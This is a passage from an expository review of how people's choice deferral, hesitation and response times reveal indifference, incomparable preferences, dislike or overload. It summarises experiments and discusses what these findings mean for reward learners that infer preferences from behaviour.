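Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, had already argued that choices can separate the two states, without using deferral. In their model people always choose, and any option that nothing else on the menu clearly beats is acceptable. The tariffs show how this differs from Gerasimou's rule:

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Torn, and free to defer (Gerasimou) | Torn, and always chooses (Eliaz and Ok) |
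|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | either | defers | either |
| A+, B | A+ | defers | either |
| A+, A | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, A, B | A+ | defers | A+ or B |

In the last column, A and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding A+ makes A unacceptable while B remains acceptable. Eliaz and Ok relax the usual consistency axiom, which rules out such cases, and treat them as the mark of indecisiveness. An indifferent person would accept both A and B or reject both.

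The two criteria therefore need different data. Eliaz and Ok's criterion needs menus containing a third option that the person prefers to one of the pair but not to the other, and a record of every option the person would accept, but most records show only the one picked. It also requires preferences to satisfy a technical condition called regularity, although *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that any choices that can be explained without this condition can also be explained with it. Gerasimou's criterion does not need this condition and can work with the pair alone, but the person must be free to defer, and the analyst must be sure that they deferred out of indecision.

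The rule a person follows also affects how easily others can exploit them. A household that accepts any swap that is not clearly worse could trade A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with a worse tariff than it started with. An assistant that recorded A and B as interchangeable could accidentally lead someone through these trades. A household that defers is protected because it would refuse the first trade.

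Researchers can ask people to select every option they find acceptable. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) let 138 people tick as many items as they liked on each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who ticked a whole menu might receive any item from it at random, so ticking an inferior item was risky. The choices of 100 participants nearly fit a complete ranking, and 83 percent of those participants had at least one tie in their ranking. So indifference seems to be common even among careful choosers. But a person who can't compare two gift cards might also tick both and leave the matter to chance. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) combines this multiple-choice format with two groups, one that must choose and one that need not, to separate indifference from an inability to compare.

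### Five headsets and the freedom to defer

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people contradict themselves less when they do not have to choose. They took five headsets of similar price but different merits and showed participants all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time. The other group could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

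A person reverses a choice by picking one headset over another on one menu and doing the opposite on a different menu. Across both experiments, 57 percent of the 128 people who had to choose never reversed a choice, compared with 71 percent of the 154 people who could defer. The difference is statistically significant in the combined data (p = 0.018) but not in either experiment alone.

Part of the gap in consistency arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. The correction reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4, with scores of 0.57 and 0.61. A separate experiment with money lotteries found no overall difference between the groups.

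The results by personality are more suggestive. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among those who had to choose, 70 percent of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47 percent of the least decisive third. Among those who could defer, the figures were 72 percent for the most decisive third and 78 percent for the least decisive. Being made to choose seems to have reduced consistency only among people who find decisions hard, as one would expect if they were picking between headsets they could not rank. However, these figures are not corrected for the number of choices, and the indecisive participants who could defer may have been more consistent partly because they made fewer choices.

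About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. Maximally dominant choice described 81 percent of them better than a complete ranking did, but a complete ranking is easy to beat here because it counts every deferral as a mistake. Maximally dominant choice fitted 30 percent of them exactly, and for some of these people the researchers could recover a single partial ranking of the headsets.

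Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so paying £1 to defer might have been a sensible way to buy information. The second experiment removed that reason, and people deferred about as often. The fee ought to rule out plain indifference, since an indifferent person gains nothing by paying to wait. But a winner paid only if the computer drew a menu on which they had deferred, so the expected cost of each deferral was less than a penny. Wanting to skip a tedious comparison would be reason enough. The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, and the researchers excluded 58 people who deferred on at least one of those, which incomparability cannot explain. (Including them made the main results stronger.)

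An earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, comes closer to the small-improvement test. Participants had to choose between a lottery and a sum of cash. They could postpone the choice for a week, or commit at once to either option and receive a slightly larger prize. An indifferent person should take the larger prize. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted refusing both improved offers as a sign of incomplete preferences, but a person who expected to learn something during the week would refuse them too.

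Indecision may also be temporary. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each further menu, even though nobody gave them any new information. Some of them were probably working out what they wanted as they chose, so a learner should not treat an inability to compare as permanent.

### What a reward learner should store

A learner that meets an indecisive person should store a set of rewards, although their average would be simpler. For the torn household, the average is the reward with a weight of 0.5, which ranks A+ above B. An assistant using it would sign the household up for A+ even though the household sometimes thinks B is better by more than a point. Burone and Decancq (2026) make a similar point about measuring well-being in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, where they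 argue that any method that turns incomplete preferences into a complete ranking has to make a value judgement about how to resolve the conflicts. Storing a range of values for each option is not enough either. A runs from 4.2 to 5.8 and A+ from 4.7 to 6.3, so the ranges overlap even though A+ is better at every weight.

This set describes the household's own uncertainty about how much green electricity matters, which does not go away when a machine watches for longer. A Bayesian learner's posterior describes the learner's uncertainty about the household, and it narrows as data arrive. A careful learner would need to represent both, by assigning probabilities to possible sets.

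Drago and colleagues model this for people comparing two recorded behaviours. Their learner accepts four answers: better, worse, equally good, and incomparable. The usual practice is to discard the incomparable pairs. In their model each answer has a score, and a softmax over the four scores gives its probability. The score for "better" is half the sum of the differences in reward, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of those differences. The household's rewards at weights 0.3 and 0.7 serve as an example. With the model's constants set to 1 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for indifference and −0.5 for incomparability, the chance of "incomparable" is 61 percent for A against B and 60 percent for A+ against B, so the small improvement hardly changes it. For A+ against A, the chance is 13 percent.

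Distinguishing indifference from an inability to compare has considerable drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves sensibly for all four answers is convex. Convexity lets a learner be sure of finding the best fit, and without it a standard fitting procedure can get stuck on a worse one. The rewards also become harder to identify. The answers determine the sum of the rewards, but a person whose rewards conflict sharply can give the same answers as someone who has milder conflicts and is quicker to say "incomparable". With two rewards, the only other ambiguity is their order, but with three or more, infinitely many different sets of rewards fit the answers equally well. The learner also ends up with a collection of courses of action that involve different trade-offs, instead of a single best one.

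Even a good record of what a person has ruled out may not show whether they are indifferent between options or unable to compare them. Giarlotta, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Pressure on Fundamental Choices*, analyse once-in-a-lifetime decisions such as how much education to get. Their consumer first compares options on personal benefit and on distance from what others are doing, discards any that are worse on both counts, and postpones the rest of the decision. Later, the consumer chooses from this shortlist based partly on what others will be doing. By then, an option that looked poor at first may be the best one, but it is no longer on the list, and they show that society as a whole can lose as a result. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens. If people do behave this way, a learner should not assume that someone would still reject an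 option they dropped early.

Storing a set of rewards also leaves an assistance agent undecided more often. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who must choose between options they cannot compare look error-prone, and a machine that is certain of their utility then never does best by deferring to them. Letting people answer "incomparable" removes this problem if they are otherwise rational. But the machine can then act only when one option is better on every reward in the set, so Benavoli and colleagues expect it to hand more decisions back to the person. In Schelling's case, it would return the choice of encyclopedia to someone who had already failed to make it.

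## Do hard choices and long menus make people put off deciding?

Thomas Schelling left the bookshop without an encyclopedia because he struggled to choose between two good ones. If people often put off choosing for this reason, a reward learner that sees a household ignore two cheaper tariffs should seriously consider that the household likes both. If they rarely do, dislike or inattention is a better guess. Early experiments made Schelling's behaviour look common, but later attempts to repeat them have given much weaker support.

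### Two pens or $1.50

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, proposed that people are more likely to delay a choice, or to look for more options, when the options they have are hard to choose between. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes one of their experiments, in which 80 students earned $1.50 for filling in a short questionnaire. Half could swap the money for a metal Zebra pen, and the other half could swap it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. Each prize normally cost just over $2. Of the students offered only the Zebra, 25 percent kept the money, compared with 53 percent of those offered both prizes.

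In the other experiment, participants looked through a list of 12 gambles and then saw two of them. For one group, these were a 65 percent chance of $15 and a 30 percent chance of $35. For the other group, the second gamble was instead a 65 percent chance of $14, which is plainly worse than the first. Everyone could choose a gamble or pay $1 to add a third, picked at random from the list, and they played their final choice for real money. The first group paid for another gamble 64 percent of the time, and the second group 40 percent.

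These results contradict value maximisation, the assumption that every option has a fixed value and people take the best one. A student who maximises value keeps the $1.50 only if it is worth more to them than every prize available, so anyone who would keep it when offered both prizes would also keep it when offered the Zebra alone. Adding the Pilot pens should therefore not have raised the share who kept the money above about 25 percent. This holds even if tastes differ between students or vary from moment to moment. Adding an option should never make an existing one more popular, a requirement economists call regularity. The gamble results violate a similar rule. Both groups had the first gamble, so the best gamble available to the first group was at least as good as the best available to the second, and the first group should have been no more tempted to search further.

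The softmax rule does even worse. If 25 percent of people keep the money when there is one pen, the odds of taking the pen are 3 to 1. The rule predicts that adding a second, equally good prize will raise the odds of taking a prize to 6 to 1, so only 14 percent will keep the money.

Regularity has one important exception, when a new option carries information. Someone who sees two attractive cameras on sale may conclude that bargains are common and keep looking. The delay would then be a sensible search rather than a sign of a hard choice.

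### Options that are close in attractiveness

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested that explanation. In the first study, 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They saw either one attractive product or that product together with a second one, and could always put off buying. A second study showed 300 students a list of five products beforehand, so the one or two available in the first shop could not teach them anything about what else was on sale. Averaged over the four purchases in each study, these were the shares who put off choosing:

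| Products available | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 41% | 36% |
| Two equally attractive products | 52% | 47% |
| One attractive and one inferior product | 28% | 18% |

The results were similar in both studies, so students' inferences about other bargains probably do not explain them. In the second study, adding an inferior product also raised the share choosing the attractive one from about 65 to 74 percent, an increase that value maximisation rules out.

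Dhar disagreed with Tversky and Shafir about the cause. Products that differed on four features caused no more deferral than products that differed on two, which is evidence against trade-offs as the explanation. Dhar argued that people defer when the options are close in overall attractiveness, because they are unsure which one they prefer. In a third study, 30 students thought aloud as they chose. Those who deferred between two evenly matched products averaged 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other. Those who made a choice averaged 2.6 about the chosen product and 1.4 about the other. In a fourth study, students who first rated how every feature would affect their choice deferred 17 percentage points more often. All these purchases were imaginary, however, so the students lost nothing by putting one off.

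### Forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, went back over the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Some repeated the original designs and others tested the same ideas in new ways. They covered three effects:

- People defer more when they face two options with a trade-off than when they face one option alone, as with the pens.
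- People defer more when they face two options with a trade-off than when one of the two is plainly better, as with the gambles.
- People defer more when a trade-off is difficult than when it is easy, which the psychologist Mary Frances Luce had reported in 1998.

Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate, and that no one has yet shown a robust link between experimentally created conflict and deferral. Their replications averaged about 670 participants each, compared with 80 in the pen experiment. With 40 students in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for that experiment's 28-point gap is about 8 to 48 points, so the original data were compatible with a much smaller effect.

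Some people may still feel torn, despite the replications. Two laptops can be shown side by side without making anyone feel conflicted, and an average over hundreds of people can hide a few who do. Shafir also describes a related finding that is not among the three effects. Neurologists and neurosurgeons had to decide which patient to operate on first. When they chose between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38 percent chose the man. When a second, very similar woman was added, 58 percent did. A learner would infer that the second group of doctors gave older men higher priority, but they may only have been avoiding a choice between the women.

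Other causes of deferral may matter more than conflict. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. This did not depend on how much the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly dominant. A learner that takes delay as a sign that people dislike the options could therefore make serious errors about the decisions they care about most, such as pensions or medical treatment.

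In a small study by Su (2023), people deferred more when the options were poor overall and when they were similar to one another, but the average value of the options was the strongest predictor. People differed considerably in how often they deferred, and 28 of the 45 participants did so on fewer than about a fifth of the choices.

### Twenty-four jams

Choice overload has a similar history. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported on a tasting booth in an upmarket grocery shop that displayed either 6 or 24 jams. According to Shafir's summary, 40 percent of shoppers stopped at the small display, and 30 percent of those bought a jam. At the large display, 60 percent stopped, but only 3 percent of those bought one. The larger display may have attracted more idle browsers, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because about 12 percent of all passing shoppers bought jam when there were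 6 kinds and fewer than 2 percent did when there were 24.

In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. According to Studies Suggest, a website that summarises psychology research, the meta-analysis covered 63 tests of choice overload and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Some tests found strong overload, and others found that people did better with more options.

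An average near zero can come from effects that cancel each other out, so researchers then looked for the conditions under which overload appears. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman identified four: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the decision task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve, such as deciding with as little effort as possible. They also noted earlier evidence that people are more likely to buy from a selection that contains a dominant option. The number of options alone is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is overloaded. A household with 50 tariffs may decide easily if one is cheaper and greener than the rest.

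### Two thresholds

Gerasimou's 2016 paper, which introduced maximally dominant choice as a model of conflict, also gives exact rules for dislike and overload. In both cases, a person who does choose always takes the option they like best, so their active choices never contradict each other.

Deferral from dislike follows a desirability threshold. The person has a complete ranking of the options and a fixed benchmark, which need not be available. They choose the best option on the menu if it is strictly better than the benchmark, and otherwise defer. Someone who defers on a whole menu must therefore also defer on any part of it. Their choices reveal how they rank the options above the benchmark, but not those below it, because they never choose any of those.

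A learner can represent this person with a wait action whose value equals the benchmark's. This creates no contradictions here, but it does when people defer because of conflict or overload. The usual softmax model with a wait action is essentially a noisy version of the desirability threshold, so a standard learner tends to infer dislike from deferral.

Under the overload rule, a person defers when a menu's complexity, such as the number of options or the time needed to go through them, exceeds a fixed limit. A single option never exceeds the limit, and adding options never makes a menu simpler. Gerasimou quotes a former shoe salesman who was told never to show a customer more than three pairs, because anyone who saw more would be unable to decide on any.

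Under a complexity threshold, a person who defers on one menu also defers on every larger menu that contains it, even if an added option is clearly the best. A person who follows maximally dominant choice would instead pick an added option that beats all the others, because it ends the conflict. The evidence on dominant options fits maximally dominant choice better. A complexity threshold could still describe people who stop reading before they reach the best option.

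Many choice records fit both the conflict rule and the complexity-threshold rule. Suppose someone with four options, W, X, Y and Z, accepts any of them when it is the only one available, takes W over X and Y over Z, and defers on every other menu. They may be unable to compare most of the options, or they may find most menus too complex. But if they take W whenever it is available and defer on every menu of two or more options without it, only the conflict rule can explain the record. Under a complexity threshold, someone who defers on X and Y would also have to defer on the larger menu of W, X and Y, yet this person takes W.

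### A value of waiting that depends on the menu

All these rules are deterministic, but real choices are noisy. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, keeps the softmax formula for the real options and lets the weight on deferral change from menu to menu:

P(choose *a* from menu *M*) = *u*(*a*) ÷ [sum of *u* over all options in *M* + *D*(*M*)]

For a softmax learner, *u*(*a*) is the exponential of β times the value of option *a*. The probability of deferring is *D*(*M*) divided by the sum of *D*(*M*) and the *u* values of all the options on the menu. If *D* is the same for every menu, this is the ordinary softmax rule with a wait action. If *D* varies, it can represent how difficult each menu is, but the odds between any two real options still do not depend on what else is on the menu.

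A special case called the power logit calculates *D* from the options. The learner works out each option's softmax probability as if deferring were impossible and raises it to a power *p* of at least 1. The probability of deferring is one minus the sum of the results. When *p* is 1, the person never defers. When *p* is 2, the person acts as if they picked an insurance plan in the morning, picked again independently in the evening, and signed up only if the two picks matched. With two equally attractive plans, the picks differ half the time, so that is how often the person defers. If they would pick one of the two plans 90 percent of the time, they defer 18 percent of the time.

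Under this rule, a longer menu can make deferral more or less likely. In Gerasimou's example, with *p* equal to 2, a menu of one good option and one very poor one leads to deferral 2 percent of the time. Adding a third option almost as good as the good one raises that to about 50 percent, and adding a fourth that is ten times as attractive as the best so far lowers it to 29 percent. A new option makes deferral less likely when it increases the menu's total value by a larger percentage than it increases the difficulty. In data on people's choices of films, the power logit often fits better than models with a fixed or random value of deferral, especially where the theory predicts it should.

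The power logit has two weaknesses. It treats options of equal value as the hardest to choose between, so it predicts that someone will choose neither of two identical cans of Coke half the time. Dhar points out that this choice is trivial because the person is indifferent. The power logit therefore cannot separate indifference from indecisiveness, and a learner still needs the small-improvement test. The model also assumes that people always accept the only option available, but a quarter of the students turned down the Zebra pen.

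A learner can fix the second problem by adding a constant to *D* for the ordinary appeal of waiting. In the pen experiment, a weight of 1 for keeping the money and 3 for each prize reproduces the observed 25 percent who kept the money when there was one pen. With *p* equal to 2, the conflict term for two equally good prizes is 6, so deferral has a total weight of 7 and the prizes have a total weight of 6. The model therefore predicts that 54 percent will keep the money. The observed share was 53 percent, while softmax predicts 14 percent. The close match is partly luck, and the same calculation is less accurate for Dhar's two studies, where it gives 57 and 56 percent compared with observed averages of 52 and 47.

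A learner can therefore multiply the conflict term by a strength *c*, where 1 is the full effect and 0 is the ordinary softmax rule. Dhar's figures imply a *c* of about 0.7 in the first study and 0.6 in the second. The softmax rule predicts that adding a second good option will greatly reduce deferral, so *c* would be above zero even if the option made no difference on average. In the pen example, it would be about 0.17. But a small positive *c* would not prove that people felt conflicted, because those who turned down one pen may not have wanted a pen at all.

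### Changing the menu to find the cause

The models predict different responses to the same change in a menu, so an assistant could learn why someone is deferring by varying what it offers. The table shows the predicted effects on the deferral rate of someone who usually defers on a menu of several options, assuming that complexity depends on the number of options.

| Change to the menu | If the cause is dislike | If the cause is conflict | If the cause is overload |
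|---|---|---|---|
| Offer one option alone | No fall | Falls | Falls |
| Remove some options | No fall | Falls only if this leaves a clear best option | Falls, whichever options go |
| Add an option worse than one already there | No change | No change or a slight rise | Rises |
| Improve every option by the same amount | Falls | No change | No change |
| Add an option better than all the others | Falls if the new option is good enough | Falls | Does not fall |

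The assistant can distinguish dislike from conflict and overload by offering several options one at a time. It can then distinguish conflict from overload by adding a clearly better option to the menu. Someone who never looks at the menu will not respond to any of these changes, so a complete lack of response points to inattention.

Adding a worse option is the least reliable test. Dhar found in both of the first two studies that placing an inferior product beside a single attractive one reduced deferral, which none of the three models predicts. Testing one person repeatedly is also difficult, because someone who has seen two tariffs will remember the second when the assistant offers only the first. They may also take a single offer as a recommendation. Comparing similar people who see different menus avoids both problems, but it shows the typical cause of deferral, which may not be the cause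 for a particular household.

### How much weight conflict and overload deserve

The experiments give a rough idea of how often conflict explains a deferral. In the pen experiment, 53 percent deferred with two prizes and 25 percent with one, so the second prize accounted for at least 28 of every 53 deferrals, or about half. In Dhar's first two studies, the share was between a fifth and a quarter. Forty replications cast doubt on the effect, so the figure for an ordinary menu should be lower still. One in ten may be a reasonable starting point when a learner knows nothing else about the person, although no study has measured it directly. The learner should let this figure vary widely between people, since some seem to defer far more readily than others.

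A learner should give menu length alone almost no weight, because its average effect is 0.02 standard deviations. It should consider overload as an explanation only when there are other signs of it, such as unfamiliar options with none clearly best and a person who wants to spend little effort on the decision.

Low starting weights do little harm if the assistant can run even one of the tests. Suppose a learner initially considers dislike nine times as likely as conflict, and expects a household to accept a single tariff 80 percent of the time if it was torn between the options and 10 percent if it disliked them. One acceptance multiplies the odds of conflict by 8, making the two explanations almost equally likely. Learning that the household would also have accepted the other tariff alone raises the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of conflict, if the two responses are independent given the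 cause.

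## What does the time taken over a decision reveal?

An assistant can also learn about a hesitating household from how long the household takes to choose. Someone who rejects a tariff in two seconds probably feels more strongly about it than someone who rejects it after a minute. Psychologists formalize this with the drift-diffusion model, which predicts both what people choose and how quickly.

### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

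Suppose a person is comparing tariff A with tariff B. In the model, they keep a running tally that starts at zero. Each consideration that comes to mind, such as a lower price or a friend's complaint about the supplier, moves the tally up if it favours A and down if it favours B. The tally moves at an average rate m, called the drift, which equals the value of A minus the value of B, but random noise also moves it up and down. The person picks A if the tally reaches an upper boundary at +a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a. A more cautious person has a higher a, so they take longer but make fewer mistakes.

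With one unit of noise, the model gives:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−2am)]

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the two options are equally good, m is zero and the mean time is a². If we score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(am). Dividing the mean choice by the mean time therefore leaves m/a, the difference in value relative to the person's caution. With a at 1:

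| Drift | Picks the better option | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.197 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.964 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 | 4 |

The formula for choices is the softmax rule with β equal to 2a, so the model gives the same choice probabilities as standard IRL and also predicts how long a decision takes.

That prediction is most useful when preferences are strong. Over 20 choices, a person with a drift of 2 has a 70 percent chance of picking the better option every time, and a person with a drift of 4 has a 99 percent chance, so a record of 20 out of 20 hardly distinguishes them. But the first person takes about twice as long on average, and 20 timed choices are usually enough to reveal the difference.

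Decision times also distinguish strong preferences from caution. A person with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 picks the better option in 88 percent of decisions. So does a person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, but they take four times as long. Observing decision times therefore lets us infer the scale of a person's rewards, at least relative to the noise in their thinking, which we cannot do from choices alone.

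### What timing adds to preference learning

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of an online shop that recommends products one at a time. Shoppers skip most of them, so the skips alone reveal little about which products they nearly bought. Response time helps distinguish those products from the ones they clearly rejected, since a slower skip suggests a closer decision.

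They also work out how much each answer contributes to an estimate of someone's preferences. If a learner repeats one comparison many times and sees only the choices, each answer contributes a² times the variance of the choice. If it also sees the decision times, each answer contributes at least the mean decision time. With a at 1 and a drift of 0.2, these figures are 0.96 and 0.99. With a drift of 2, they are 0.07 and 0.48. Timing therefore adds almost nothing when the options are close, but makes an answer nearly seven times as informative when one option is clearly better.

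To test this, Li and colleagues fitted the model to three sets of real choices about food, including one with 42 people and one with 31. They then simulated each person's answers and gave a learning algorithm a fixed amount of answering time to find that person's favourite option. The algorithm consistently made fewer mistakes when it used response times.

Their method averages many answers to the same comparison, but most preference datasets contain each comparison only once. A learner then has to estimate the mean time for each comparison from other data, and errors in that estimate distort the inferred reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add a correction term to the learner's objective so that small errors in the estimate largely cancel out. They prove that, for rewards linear in an option's features, the error grows exponentially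 with the size of the rewards when the learner uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses times. They also tested the method on a dataset of roughly 500,000 generated images, taking the "true" reward from an existing scoring model and simulating the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model. The corrected method was more accurate than learning from choices alone.

In both projects, the simulated people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results show how much a learner would gain if real people behaved this way, but not whether they do.

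Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested the idea on data from 100 people who had each made about 140 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted one model to the first 100 choices and another to the same choices plus response times, then predicted the remaining 40 or so. The error rate was 7.5 percent with choices alone and 6.3 percent with times included. Including times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 percent of people, which made them look more patient. A learner that ignores timing may therefore slightly overestimate how much people dislike waiting.

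Results from the text comparisons that developers use to train language models are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming an exact link between time and preference. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger differences in value. Because it compares each person only with themselves, naturally slow people do not look indifferent. In simulations, the method matched a standard learner while using 61 to 83 percent of the data.

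On MultiPref, a real dataset from 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked much better and improved scores on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form may explain why response times didn't help. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, so the recorded time included much more than the decision.

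### Learning from people who disagree

Response times can also reveal when a majority's mild preference hides a minority's strong one. Suppose 80 percent of households slightly prefer tariff A, with a drift of 0.3 towards A, and 20 percent strongly prefer tariff B, with a drift of 2 towards B. With a boundary of 1, 52 percent choose A. A learner that fits one reward to everyone's choices therefore infers an average preference for A, although the average drift is 0.16 towards B. The response times give some evidence of the minority's stronger preference, since households that choose B take 0.77 time units on average and those that choose A take 0.97.

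In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate people's average preference. They first estimate the boundary from the distribution of response times, then give faster choices more weight. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.25 time units counts three times as much as one made after 0.5. They prove that the estimate converges to the true average preference even if each person is anonymous and answers only once, which choices alone cannot guarantee.

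The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same experiment on money now or later. It measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the direction of the average of individual people's preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. The estimator using decision times scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone, so the standard method was already nearly right on this data. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more cautious than others, the more cautious people's strong preferences will look mild and count for less.

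Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few examples of their choices, without further training. They prove that a simple one-layer version cannot adapt correctly to everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also receives response times. Choices alone are not enough because this version can only apply a linear formula to the examples, and average choices are not a linear function of a person's values. The ratio of mean choice to mean response time is linear in those values. The proof does not rule out that a more flexible model could adapt correctly from choices alone.

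### When the person reaches no boundary in time

In all these studies people eventually chose. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) extends the same kind of model to people who don't. In this version, each option has its own tally, and each decision has a time limit, which can vary from one decision to the next. The person chooses an option if its tally reaches the threshold before the limit, and otherwise defers. Anything that slows the tallies makes deferral more likely, such as the options being close in value or all rather poor.

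Fifty-eight people tested the model by choosing between pairs of popular films. Each person saw the same 100 pairs twice. In one round they had to choose, and in the other they could press a key to say that they couldn't decide. There was no deadline. When people could defer, they did so 23 percent of the time, although six never did.

| Situation | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Had to choose, on pairs the person deferred in the other round | 2.58 seconds |
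| Had to choose, on pairs the person did not defer | 1.87 seconds |
| Free to defer, and chose a film | 1.52 seconds |
| Free to defer, and deferred | 1.73 seconds |

The pattern fits a time limit after which people stop deliberating and defer. People deferred on the pairs that took them longest when they had to choose, and the option to defer made the slowest choices disappear. A fitted model with a time limit described 68 percent of participants better than one in which deferral was unrelated to time, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

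Bhatia and Mullett point out that a time limit is mathematically identical to random distraction. The model makes the same predictions whether a person gives up because they have thought for long enough or because the phone rings.

Even so, a learner can use the model without knowing which it was. Suppose a is 1 and interruptions arrive at random, on average once every 3.3 time units. The single-tally formulas then give a 24 percent chance of deferral when the drift is 0.2 and 13 percent when it is 2, so a deferral multiplies the odds that the options are close, rather than far apart, by only about 1.8. How long the person had been thinking matters much more. The chance of still being undecided after 2 time units is 10 percent with the smaller drift and 0.3 percent with the larger one, so a deferral at that point multiplies the odds by about 37. After 0.2 time units, most people would still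 be undecided with either drift, so a deferral multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

### Quick refusals

The small study of deferral from the previous section suggests that a fast deferral can reveal a lot about the options. It would reveal almost nothing if people deferred only because they ran out of time. In *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, Su, Leng and Shenhav showed people sets of products and asked whether they wanted to choose now or later. The participants knew they would have to come back to any set they put off. The 17 people who deferred most often put off low-value sets faster than high-value ones. If a time limit had caused their deferrals, they would have been slower to put off the low-value sets, because evidence for weak options builds up slowly.

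Su and colleagues explain this with a separate check, in which the person gathers evidence about whether the whole set is good enough to choose from. The further the set falls below their standard, the faster they postpone the choice. This explanation resembles the desirability threshold described earlier, but it also predicts how quickly people postpone.

The standard depends on what the person is trying to do. When Su and colleagues asked people to remove the product they liked least, the pattern reversed and people tended to put off the high-value sets. A quick deferral may therefore mean that the options don't suit the task, even if the person likes them. The study had only 56 participants, and the finding about speed comes from a small group of them.

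Both explanations can be right. In the film experiment, each extra point in a pair's average rating, on a seven-point scale, roughly halved the odds of deferral, and each extra point of difference between the two films lowered the odds by about 30 percent. A learner could therefore include both a quality check and a time limit in its model of the person. It would then treat a quick deferral mainly as evidence that the options are poor for the purpose, and a slow one mainly as evidence that they are close in value.

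Putting off a choice did not seem to help people make it. When Su and colleagues had participants return to the product sets they had deferred, the participants' choices matched their earlier product ratings less well than the choices they had made immediately. Some of this gap is to be expected because people had deferred the sets they found hardest.

### Thinking as a way of gathering information

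People often don't know at first which option suits them, and thinking can be a sensible way to find out. The drift-diffusion model also describes someone who receives noisy information about two options over time, incurs a constant penalty for each moment of waiting, and must decide when to stop.

Suppose a household knows how far apart two tariffs are but not which is better. Choosing the wrong one costs L, and each unit of thinking time costs c. A higher boundary makes mistakes rarer but takes longer. The expected total cost is L times the chance of a mistake plus c times the mean time. The boundary that minimises it satisfies:

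c/L = m² ÷ [sinh(2am) + 2am]

Here sinh(x) is half the difference between exp(x) and exp(−x). With a drift of 1, a household with a boundary of 1 behaves as if losing a unit of time were 18 percent as bad as making a mistake. With a boundary of 2, the figure is 3 percent. A learner that has inferred the boundary from choices and times can run this calculation backwards to find how bad the household considers lost time relative to a mistake. But it learns only this ratio, so a household that deliberates for a long time may have a lot at stake or may just have time to spare.

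In 2020, Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed inverse active sensing, a method that applies similar reasoning to people who choose both what information to gather and when to stop, such as a doctor ordering tests before a diagnosis. From the tests and the stopping point, the method infers how the doctor weighs accuracy against delay and the cost of testing.

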